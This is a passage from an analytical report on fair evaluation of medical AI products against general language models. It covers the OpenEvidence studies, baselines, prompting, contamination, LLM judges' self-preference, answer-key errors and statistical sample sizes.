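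The 24.7 points are the difference between OpenEvidence's win and loss rates in head-to-head comparisons, not a difference in error rates. Physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38.1% of comparisons, than Gemini in 40.6% and than GPT-5.5 in 45.0%. These figures imply that, overall, they preferred the other answer in roughly 17% of comparisons and saw no difference in about 42%. A preferred answer may avoid a serious mistake in the other or be only slightly more precise, and both answers in a tie may be wrong.

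Length probably accounts for some of GPT-5.5's poor results. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as those from Claude and Gemini, so length does not explain its lead over those two.

### OpenEvidence's part in the second study

OpenEvidence supplied the queries, sent out the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues say that they have no affiliation with the company and that they agreed the data collection plan with it in advance. They also fixed the statistical analysis beforehand and hid the systems' names from the statistician. These precautions make it hard to bias the analysis, but the company still influenced which questions and physicians entered the study.

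The company emailed 12,000 physicians from 16 June, four days after *Nature Medicine* published the first study. Only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and 78 of these had OpenEvidence accounts. Physicians who like the product may have been more willing to take part, and regular users may recognise or prefer its style even when its answers are unlabelled. OpenEvidence also did better among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin.

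Feng and colleagues have published the questions, answers and ratings, so independent specialists could grade the same answers. This is not possible with the hospital queries in the first study.

### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its queries from users of the kind of system that won. Clinicians at NYU Langone had entered their queries into a version of GPT, while physicians in the second study had entered theirs into OpenEvidence. Doctors may well use the two for different purposes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each study tested the systems mainly on tasks for which doctors already preferred the kind of system that won.

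The source of the queries cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because they also differ on questions from HealthBench, a test built by OpenAI. The frontier models did better on these questions in the first study, but OpenEvidence beat the general models by 14.1 points for accuracy in the second. Its lead was larger on its own users' queries, at 24.7 points, which suggests that familiar questions helped it.

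On HealthBench, the first study had three frontier models score each answer against fixed criteria, while the second had specialists compare two answers using their own judgment. Feng and colleagues argue that specialists are better judges of answers in their field, and they criticise the first study's hospital test for using only 12 physicians, all from one institution and not known to have been matched to topics. But their own physicians did not agree closely either. Their weighted kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for most qualities and 0.09 for ease of verification. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, too little time to check much against the literature.

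OpenEvidence may also have improved. The first study used its answers from late 2025 for HealthBench and from February 2026 for the hospital queries, and the second used the version available on 15 June. Newer frontier models are a less likely explanation for the reversal, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It had the highest rating in the first and lost to OpenEvidence in the second.

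Feng and colleagues also obtained the answers differently. They used an OpenEvidence API because copying text from the website can damage its formatting or cut it short, and they displayed all answers in the same layout. If copying had affected the answers in the first study, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's scores for clarity, which is where it did worst. But if the website itself is hard to read, the second study removed a fault that doctors would encounter.

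Together, the studies suggest that OpenEvidence's current version is a good choice for the short clinical questions its users ask, and that frontier models are at least as good for the wider mix of questions hospital staff ask a chatbot. They therefore do not support a general ranking of medical products and frontier models. Neither study counted errors against an established set of correct answers to these real queries, so neither shows how many mistakes a doctor would avoid by switching.

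### Safety and citations

A third result from medicine is close to a tie. *First, do NOHARM*, a 2025 benchmark from Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, is designed to measure the safety of medical recommendations. According to one of the referees in the *Peer Review File*, a specialised model very narrowly beat the best mass-market model on it. Vishwanath and colleagues added the benchmark to their discussion and acknowledged that tests of knowledge and communication may miss clinical risk. A small lead on one test is weak evidence for specialised products in general, but it counts against the view that frontier models are clearly safer.

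Medical products may also have the advantage of providing citations that doctors can check. The first study did not assess citation quality. In the second, physicians gave OpenEvidence its largest lead, 38.8 points, for the quality of its sources. But those physicians saw only the text of the answers, so they were judging the sources mentioned there. Results were similar among physicians who could see the citations, though the citations may have revealed which system wrote an answer.

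Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked whether OpenEvidence's references exist. They collected all 4,979 citations from its answers to 150 prompts and found none that they could confirm as fabricated. If the citations were independent, this would put the true fabrication rate below about 0.06%. The study did not test whether the references supported the claims they were cited for. Lexis+ AI's answer about the fictional judge also cited a real document.

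## What makes the general-model baseline fair

The two OpenEvidence studies disagreed partly because they used different questions and different versions of the products. Every comparison of grounded and general models involves choices like these, and some can reverse the result without changing how much the domain data contribute.

### Size and date

General models of similar size can differ widely in accuracy. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions in September 2026. On MedQA, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from July 2024, scored 67.5%, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model from March 2026, scored 91.9%. Both general models are about twice MedGemma's size, and depending on which one is the baseline, MedGemma wins by 18 points or loses by 6. Neither difference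 measures the effect of the medical training, because neither general model is the one that Google adapted.

Model size also affects the comparison. The larger of two models from the same company was 8.7 points more accurate on average, which is more than the gain of about six points that Doll and colleagues' smaller models got from German medical text.

An adapted model looks better against an outdated general model than against a newer one. The baseline can even change during a study. The December 2025 preprint of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the version published in *Nature Medicine* replaced all three with newer models. One referee remarked in the *Peer Review File* that such studies partly test how new a model is. That helps general models,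 because their developers update them more often.

Testing a weak and a strong base model, each with and without grounding, separates these effects. The error rates in this grid are invented.

| | Without grounding | With grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 40% | 30% |
| Strong base model | 15% | 12% |

Grounding reduces errors for both models, by 10 points for the weak one and 3 points for the strong one. Suppose a review averages 100 results with grounding and 100 without. Researchers mostly adapt small open models, so 80 of the grounded results come from the weak model, while 80 of the ungrounded ones come from the strong model. The average error rates are 26.4% with grounding and 20% without, so grounding appears to cause errors. If the proportions were reversed, the averages would be 15.6% and 35%, and grounding would appear to reduce errors by 19 points, nearly twice its effect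 on the weak model.

The solution is to fill in all four cells and compare only within rows. Researchers often can't train the strongest models because their weights are secret, but they can nearly always put documents in the prompt.

### Prompting effort

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, while GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five solved examples in its prompt. Med-PaLM 2's apparent advantage may not have come from fine-tuning alone, because Google had also put far more work into prompting it, using as many as 44 calls to the model for a single question.

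Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, put similar effort into prompting GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in the benchmark's training set. The researchers discard any question it gets wrong.
2. For each test question, a search finds the five most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
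3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. The written reasoning added 3.4 points. Including solved examples in the prompt and taking the most common of several answers each added 2.2, though this breakdown depends on the order in which the researchers added them. Medprompt also raised scores by 7.3 points over a zero-shot prompt on exams in mostly non-medical subjects such as accounting and law, compared with 7.1 points on the medical tests. It seems to have made GPT-4 better at exams generally rather than at medicine in particular.

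The researchers set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to check that they had not fitted the method to the test. Average accuracy across the nine medical tests was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest.

Medprompt relied on solved exam questions, so it does not prove that a general model needs no domain data, though people often cite it as proof. Med-PaLM 2 had also trained on parts of the same benchmarks. The Medprompt result shows that a developer with such examples could beat the best specialised model without changing GPT-4's weights, but not that GPT-4 was better zero-shot. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 scored only 78.9% on MedQA.

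When researchers put more effort into tuning the prompt for one model, usually their own, the comparison favours that model. Jeong and colleagues could make medical models appear to beat general models in most comparisons largely by choosing prompts that suited only the medical models.

A more recent test suggests that no single prompting method is best for every task. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-4o-mini, using 200 questions from each of six test sets on subjects such as maths, logic and social situations. Zero-shot prompting averaged 74.5%. The highest average, 78.3%, came from retrieving five similar solved examples from a pool of 300. Having a model rewrite the instructions did not help on average.

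Retrieved examples raised accuracy in elementary maths from 54.5% to 66.0%, but zero-shot prompting did best on BoolQ, where every question comes with the passage needed to answer it.

Krazius and colleagues compared only the best result on each test with the second best, and found no statistically significant differences. They did not test whether the maths gain over zero-shot prompting could be due to chance. They also told the model to give its answer without explanation, which prevented the written reasoning that had helped most in Medprompt.

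To make prompting fair, researchers can try the same number of prompts for every model on separate validation questions. They should also report the result for a plain prompt, since most users will never tune their prompts.

### Zero-shot prompting of models that reason and search

A plain prompt handicaps a general model less than it did in 2023, because newer models do much of what Medprompt did without special prompting. OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason before answering. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama et al., 2024) reports that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple zero-shot prompt. Adding five solved examples lowered its score, although taking a majority vote over several answers still helped.

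Two models prompted zero-shot can now use very different amounts of computation. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question, including the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B used about 1,700. Some of Qwen's 24-point lead on MedQA may come from longer reasoning rather than greater medical knowledge. If an adapted model answers in a sentence while the general model writes pages of reasoning, the comparison favours the general model. Researchers can set the same token limit for both, or at least report each model's token use and cost.

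Web search changes the comparison even more. The general models in the *Nature Medicine* study could search the web in every run, so their lead over the medical products does not show that a model does not need documents.

Researchers measuring what a set of documents adds to a model should turn off the general model's search. A hospital choosing between products should leave it on, because its doctors would have search and turning it off would favour the medical product. Both should report the baseline as "zero-shot, closed-book" or "zero-shot with search", not just "zero-shot".

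### Training on the test task

A model may do well on a test because its developers prepared it for that kind of test, even if it has never seen the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". For example, some developers add instructions and exam-style questions to the pretraining data, and others choose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

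The researchers compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* · *N*.

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the amount of pretraining computation, and *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at the same *C*.

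That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

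Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models on this practice data gave them a lead of about the same size over the untreated ones. The second changed how the questions were asked. In the "options hidden" version, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option whose text it rates most probable after the question. The table shows the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

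| Test | Options hidden | Options listed | Options listed, after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models did better only on multiple-choice questions. If they had memorised the questions, they would probably have done better in both formats. They seem to have improved at multiple choice without gaining much knowledge.

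Training on exam-style questions can favour either the grounded or the general model. A medical model trained on exam questions has an advantage over its base model on exams, which is why Jeong and colleagues left the Med42 models out of their exam comparisons. Similarly, a new general model trained on many multiple-choice questions has an advantage over an older medical model.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task data before testing it. This can have a large effect on the comparison. Lang1's biggest lead over general models shrank sharply once Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned those models on the same hospital cases.

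One objection is that customers are often paying for this preparation. A law firm that buys a model fine-tuned to label contracts doesn't care how well another model would do after the same fine-tuning, unless the firm can do the fine-tuning itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such preparation cheating, and compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban. But their method helps a developer choose which model to build on, and the unadjusted result is more relevant to a buyer who will use the product as it comes.

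The objection is much weaker when the preparation helps only with the format of the test, because real patients don't come with a list of answers to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from three of their four test sets, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points. MedGemma 27B was about a point ahead of the general model Mistral Large 3 with the options, but the study's cost figures imply that it was about nine points behind without them.

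This is weak evidence that medical training makes models depend on the answer options, because both medical models come from one company and MedGemma 4B's drop was close to average on one of the three test sets. Some questions may also be too vague to answer without options. Still, a buyer who looked only at the multiple-choice scores might have picked the wrong model for open questions.

### Contamination

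Developers can check whatever training data they hold for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that outsiders can't run such checks because they lack access to the training data, and that developers publish no overlap figures for most models.

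Other researchers have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus, one of the two best general models on MedQA, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest model reconstructed 9.3%. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. Even if memorisation explained that whole difference, it would add only about two points to Qwen's overall score.

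This estimate is rough because a model may have learned an answer without being able to reconstruct the question, or may reconstruct a question from its unusual options without having been trained on it. The MedGemma models reconstructed 17.9% and 15.5% of the questions, so contamination may have favoured the strongest general models by less than a point on this calculation.

General models probably benefit from contamination more often, because they train on more of the web. An adapted model benefits if its developers used the benchmark's own questions or websites that discuss them. In a matched comparison, contamination can also make the measured gain understate the real one. Suppose grounding lowers a model's error rate on unseen questions from 40% to 30%. If the base model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 test questions, grounding can help only with the other 70, and the measured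 error rates are 28% and 21%, a gain of seven points instead of ten.

Testing a model on questions written after its training data ended mostly avoids the problem of memorisation. Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on 275 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the model's training data ended. It scored 98.2%, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main reason for its high scores on older exams.

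But new questions also test whether a model's knowledge is up to date. In LiveMedBench, 32 of the 38 models scored lower on cases dated after their training data ended, by at most 4 points. Yan and colleagues attribute this to both contamination and outdated knowledge. When they gave six of the models retrieved documents for cases from January 2026, GLM-4.5's score rose from 16.2% to 20.5%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Outdated knowledge may therefore explain much of GLM-4.5's drop, though documents might have helped it with older cases too. A test with new questions favours systems with current documents, which is reasonable if users will also ask about recent changes.

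Using new questions offers less protection against leaked answers if the model can search the web. LiveMedBench takes its cases from online medical communities, so a model with search might find the physician's original reply. Private questions, such as the hospital queries in the *Nature Medicine* study, avoid this problem.

### Questions written from the retrieved documents

Some tests, like Vollmer and colleagues' cancer questions, are written from the same documents that the system searches. These tests favour retrieval because they mainly measure how well the system looks things up.

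To build LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues searched the medical literature and discarded any case where the physician's advice contradicted what they found. They later used the same retrieval method to test whether documents improve the models' answers. The reference answers in the remaining cases therefore tend to agree with the retrieved text, which probably makes retrieval look somewhat more useful than it otherwise would.

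A test written from the same documents the model retrieves can greatly overstate the benefit for ordinary users. Suppose a guideline covers 20% of the questions that doctors ask. On those questions, retrieval lowers the error rate from 50% to 10%. On the rest, irrelevant passages raise it from 15% to 17%. The error rate would fall by 40 points on a test written from the guideline, but by only 6.4 points across all the questions doctors ask.

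A lookup test is appropriate when users need to know what a particular document says. A nurse who asks about the hospital's blood-thinner protocol needs the answer in that protocol, even if another hospital does things differently. The same is true of a lawyer asking about the terms of a contract. However, the general model should get the document too, because a user could paste it into the chat. Otherwise, the test only shows that a model does better with the document than without it, which is little evidence of a specialised product's value.

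To support broader claims, researchers should collect questions from users before looking at the document store. They should keep the questions that the store can't answer and report the results on them separately.

### A minimum design

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether adding its own documents to a model would reduce errors. A fair test would need at least the following:

1. Test a small model and one of the strongest available models, each with and without the documents. If the hospital is also considering a finished product, test it as sold, alongside a general chatbot with search.
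2. Run all the tests within a few weeks, and record the exact versions.
3. Try the same number of prompts for each model on separate validation questions, with the same limits on reasoning, repeated answers and search. Report the results for a plain prompt as well.
4. Give every model the same solved examples, or give none to any of them. If a product comes already trained on the task, test it both as sold and against a general model fine-tuned on similar examples.
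5. Use recent, unpublished questions from the hospital's staff, and make sure that neither the document store nor a web search contains the test questions with their answers. Note which questions the documents can answer.

If the hospital can do only two runs, it should test the strongest model it would use, once with the documents and once without. The model's size, age and training are then the same in both runs, and the result applies to a system the hospital could adopt.

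## Graders, answer keys and sample sizes

The measured gap in errors between a grounded and a general model can change with the grader or the answer key. On a short test, it can also be due to chance alone.

### Language models as judges

Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Zhao and colleagues found LLM judges in 41 of the 157 studies they reviewed. Only 15 of the 41 reported any safeguard against bias in the judge.

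Feng and colleagues, whose physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models, also tested whether those models could have replaced the physicians. Each model rated the same pairs of answers on the same five qualities, without the systems' names and in random order. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

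Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Averaged over the five qualities, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20. Four systems form six pairs per quality, or 30 in total, so GPT-5.5's score implies that it put 12 pairs in the physicians' order and 18 in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians had ranked them last. These correlations are imprecise, because swapping two neighbouring systems changes tau for that quality by 0.33. The judges also tended to report larger gaps between systems than the physicians did.

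GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias, since a model may rank its answers first because they are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two explanations. Eight general models answered the 620 physician questions from Feng and colleagues' study, and each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. For each answer, the researchers calculated

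self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is three places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing better answers does not in itself raise a model's self-preference score.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and GPT-5.6 Terra (2.22). Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges usually ranked it first too, so its gap was only 0.97 places.

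Hiding the models' names does not stop them from favoring their own answers. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The models probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' judgments, so their results don't show which judge is most accurate.

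When a general model judges a comparison between itself and a specialised product, self-preference favours the general model. It could favour the product instead if the vendor built the product on the judge's model, and outsiders may not know whether the vendor did. A 2026 review by Li and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues cite, found that OpenAI's models are used most often as judges in medical benchmarking.

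Using several judges might seem to solve this, but Feng and colleagues' panel of all three models had a correlation of −0.07 with the physicians, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. Panels add little if their members make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this with a standard formula. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as

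*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and on one set of 400 answer pairs they chose the better answer 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from another dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single judge beat the panel. Adding weaker open models can help because they make different mistakes. Five of them raised the value of a panel of six frontier judges from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges on the first dataset.

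LLM judges do better on some tasks. Nananukul and Kejriwal used one to check whether short medical answers matched an answer key, and an outside veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models agreed with the original experts more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. Matching a short diagnosis to a key is much easier than deciding which of two long answers gives better advice, so a judge that passes a check on one task still needs to be checked on the other.

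### Graders who recognise the system

Human graders can be biased too, particularly if they know which answers came from the grounded system. Vollmer and colleagues hid the models' names from their three experts, but the version of ChatGPT with access to the cancer guideline cited it in 89.3% of its answers, while the models without access cited sources in at most 25.3%. The researchers therefore deleted all citations and references to supplied documents, shuffled the answers and had the experts grade them again.

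Vollmer and colleagues also asked the experts to guess whether each answer had used the guideline. The experts were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspect that retrieval-based answers are recognisable because they are more complete and closer to the guideline. If so, editing the answers to hide the difference would also remove what makes them better.

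The experts agreed closely, but graders who share an expectation will agree whether or not it is correct. The average score of the ChatGPT version with the guideline rose from 3.80 in the first round of grading to 4.78 in the second, and Vollmer and colleagues think the experts' expectations may have contributed.

They responded by ranking the evidence by how little it depended on judgment. The search logs came first, then the LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts on hallucination, and last its accuracy scores and the human ratings. This order is sensible for avoiding bias, but the top-ranked measures are the least informative about accuracy. The logs show that the search found the right passages and that the answers cited them. A model without the guideline could not have cited it, even if its answer was accurate.

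The judge is also less independent than it seems, because Vollmer and colleagues validated it against the same experts who had recognised the answers. They acknowledge that it may share the experts' bias. Its verdicts on hallucination are still the study's strongest evidence that retrieval reduced errors, because the judge had to compare each answer with a reference.

Feng and colleagues' results show how much such cues might matter. The table gives OpenEvidence's win difference (wins minus losses) in percentage points. The last four rows combine physicians who saw citations with those who did not.

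| Comparisons included | Accuracy | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Citations hidden | +24.7 | +26.2 |
| Citations shown | +35.7 | +59.7 |
| OpenEvidence's answer longer | +35.9 | +43.5 |
| OpenEvidence's answer shorter | +17.2 | +28.1 |
| Physician has an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 | +40.6 |
| Physician has no account | +22.6 | +33.7 |

The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see citations or not, so the citations probably caused most of the jump in ease of verification, which is a real advantage. The 11-point rise for accuracy is harder to interpret, because citations may have helped physicians spot errors, made the answers look more authoritative, or revealed which system wrote them.

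Answer length had a larger effect on the general models. Claude's win difference for accuracy was +7.1 when its answer was longer and −20.9 when it was shorter, and Gemini's fell from +6.1 to −25.5. Longer answers may contain more correct information, so this may not all be bias. LLM judges also favor longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better.

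A preference for long answers can't explain Vollmer and colleagues' result, since retrieval made the answers shorter. But it could easily distort a comparison between a chatbot that gives long answers and a product that gives short ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking both systems for answers of the same length, provided they also report results for the answers users would normally see.

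### Errors in the answer key

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, but some of their answer keys are wrong. Suppose that a share *k* of the keys is wrong and that every answer to those questions counts as an error. A model with a true error rate of *e* then has a measured error rate of

(1 − *k*) · *e* + *k*.

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a general model's true error rate of 4% appears as 8.8%, and a grounded model's true rate of 2% appears as 6.9%. The measured gap of 1.9 points is close to the true gap of 2, but grounding seems to have removed about a fifth of the errors when it removed half. This distortion grows as models improve, because mistakes in the key make up a larger share of the measured errors.

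An error rate of 5% in an answer key is realistic. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) manually checked part of MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contain errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal also cite an earlier audit of ten common machine-learning test sets, which found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average.

Some medical test questions cannot be answered. A physician who reviewed four medical test sets for *Medmarks* (2026) found questions that refer to a missing photograph or summary. One question asks for the right blade angle for cleaning teeth but gives only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as options.

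Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for possible errors in the answer key to their 3,076 medical questions. All twelve of their main models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage daily activities, is enough on its own to judge outcomes after a stroke. All twelve models answered "no", but the answer in the key is "yes".

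The researchers then used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review these 107 questions and another 445 on which the four best models disagreed. It marked the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 and 60 of the 445. These 125 questions make up 4% of the test. No clinician confirmed Claude's assessments, and it may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking.

Expert disagreement with an answer key doesn't prove the key wrong either. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. On 97 of them, neither clinician gave the answer in the key. Errors in the key could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the questions or the clinicians' UK training, since the exam follows US practice.

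A faulty answer key usually affects both systems, so it is more likely to obscure the difference between them than to reverse it. *ClinicalBench* (2026) makes this argument about its own reference answers, which caused 63% of the cases where its automatic scoring wrongly rejected an answer. Similarly, removing the 125 suspicious questions did not change the ranking of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models.

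Errors in the answer key especially affect the scores of grounded models. If a key still lists 700 mg as the starting dose of donanemab, a system that retrieves the current label will lose a point for correctly answering 350 mg, while a general model with outdated knowledge will gain one. But a model fine-tuned on questions from the same source may have learned the key's mistakes and may get credit for repeating them.

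Faulty keys can also penalise a system for declining to answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations based on patient notes. Some of its questions can't be answered, but the key gives an answer. The audit recommends changing those entries to "not available" so that a model scores a point for abstaining.

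### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a general model answers 90% of questions correctly and a grounded one 92%. If researchers test them on separate sets of questions, the number they need for each system is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 3,200 questions per system, or 6,400 in total. With only 100 questions per system, a test could reliably detect a gap of about 15 points, such as 75% against 90%.

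Giving both systems the same questions is usually much more efficient. This table shows invented results for 1,000 shared questions.

| | Grounded model right | Grounded model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General model right | 890 | 10 |
| General model wrong | 30 | 70 |

The models still score 90% and 92%. On 960 questions they were both right or both wrong, so those questions don't help to decide which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 40. If the models were equally good, each should win about 20 of them, but the grounded model won 30. The test statistic is

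(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10,

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.002. The same two scores on separate sets of 1,000 questions would give a *p*-value of about 0.12, too weak to rule out chance.

The number of shared questions needed depends on how often exactly one model is right. If that happens on 4% of questions, as in the table, about 780 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it happens on 10%, researchers need about 1,960. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would happen on about 16%, and the number would rise to 3,200 again. A grounded model and its own base model are likely to share many errors, so comparisons between them should benefit most from using the same questions.

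Researchers often miss this advantage because they check whether two confidence intervals overlap. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe their four best models as unseparated because the models' intervals overlap. By their reported scores, however, Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 46 more questions correctly than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the four models disagreed on only 445 questions. Even if these two had disagreed on all 445, McNemar's statistic would be 46²/445, or 4.8, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The difference might not be significant after a correction for comparing several pairs of models, but overlapping intervals alone don't show that the models are equally accurate.

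Repeated answers and extra graders are poor substitutes for more questions. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that they needed 108 observations per model, and they counted 150 by asking 50 questions three times each. But differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy scores, so the three answers to each question largely repeated one another. The 150 answers were equivalent to at most about 62 independent ones, by the formula for judges with correlated errors. The researchers later used a statistical model that allowed for the repetition, and their main conclusions held.

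Hossain and colleagues tested the same mistake with ten judges and samples of 100 answer pairs. One kind of answer looked significantly better in 79% of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

### What a pooled estimate leaves out

A meta-analysis can combine small studies into a large sample, but its average is useful only if the studies measured something similar. Reviewers commonly report I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results on diagnosing rare diseases and reported an I² of 99.6%.

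A figure this high partly reflects the size of the studies. With about 2,000 cases per result, chance explains very little of even a modest difference between results, and these results differ a great deal. On average, the systems ranked the correct diagnosis first in 43.3% of cases, with a 95% interval of 35.1% to 51.6%. That interval describes the average, so a hospital's own result could fall well outside it. Given the review's estimate of how much the true results vary, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from about 10% to 80%.

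A single system's results can vary widely between test sets. DeepRare, which works through cases in several steps, ranked the right diagnosis first in 29% of cases on one test set and 73% on another.

The review's "augmented" group also combines methods that fail in different ways. MINT, a fine-tuned system in that group, was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training data, but in only 7.0% when it had not. A model with retrieval was right in 13.8% of cases involving the diseases MINT had not seen. An average for the whole group hides this difference, which matters to developers choosing between fine-tuning and retrieval.

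Zhao and colleagues did not pool their 157 studies because the tasks, systems and outcomes differed too much. If five studies found that retrieval from one guideline lowered a weak model's error rate by 20 points, and five others found that searching a huge library raised a strong model's error rate by 4 points, the average would be an improvement of 8 points. None of the ten studies would have found that result, and it would mislead users of both systems.

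The direction of a difference may carry over to new settings better than its size. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) compared twelve methods of predicting events from health records, mostly not language models. The methods ranked similarly on two hospital datasets, but on individual clinical tasks, 15% to 17% of the comparisons between two methods went against the average ranking.

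Selective publication can inflate an average even when the studies are alike. Suppose grounding raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, and many teams each test this with a different set of 100 questions for each system. Only about 7% of the teams would find a significant improvement. If journals published only those results, the average published gain would be almost 10 points, when the true gain is 2.

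Nguyen and colleagues list no test for selective publication among their methods. They also took their figures from each paper's abstract, where researchers tend to put their best results, and this may have added to any bias.
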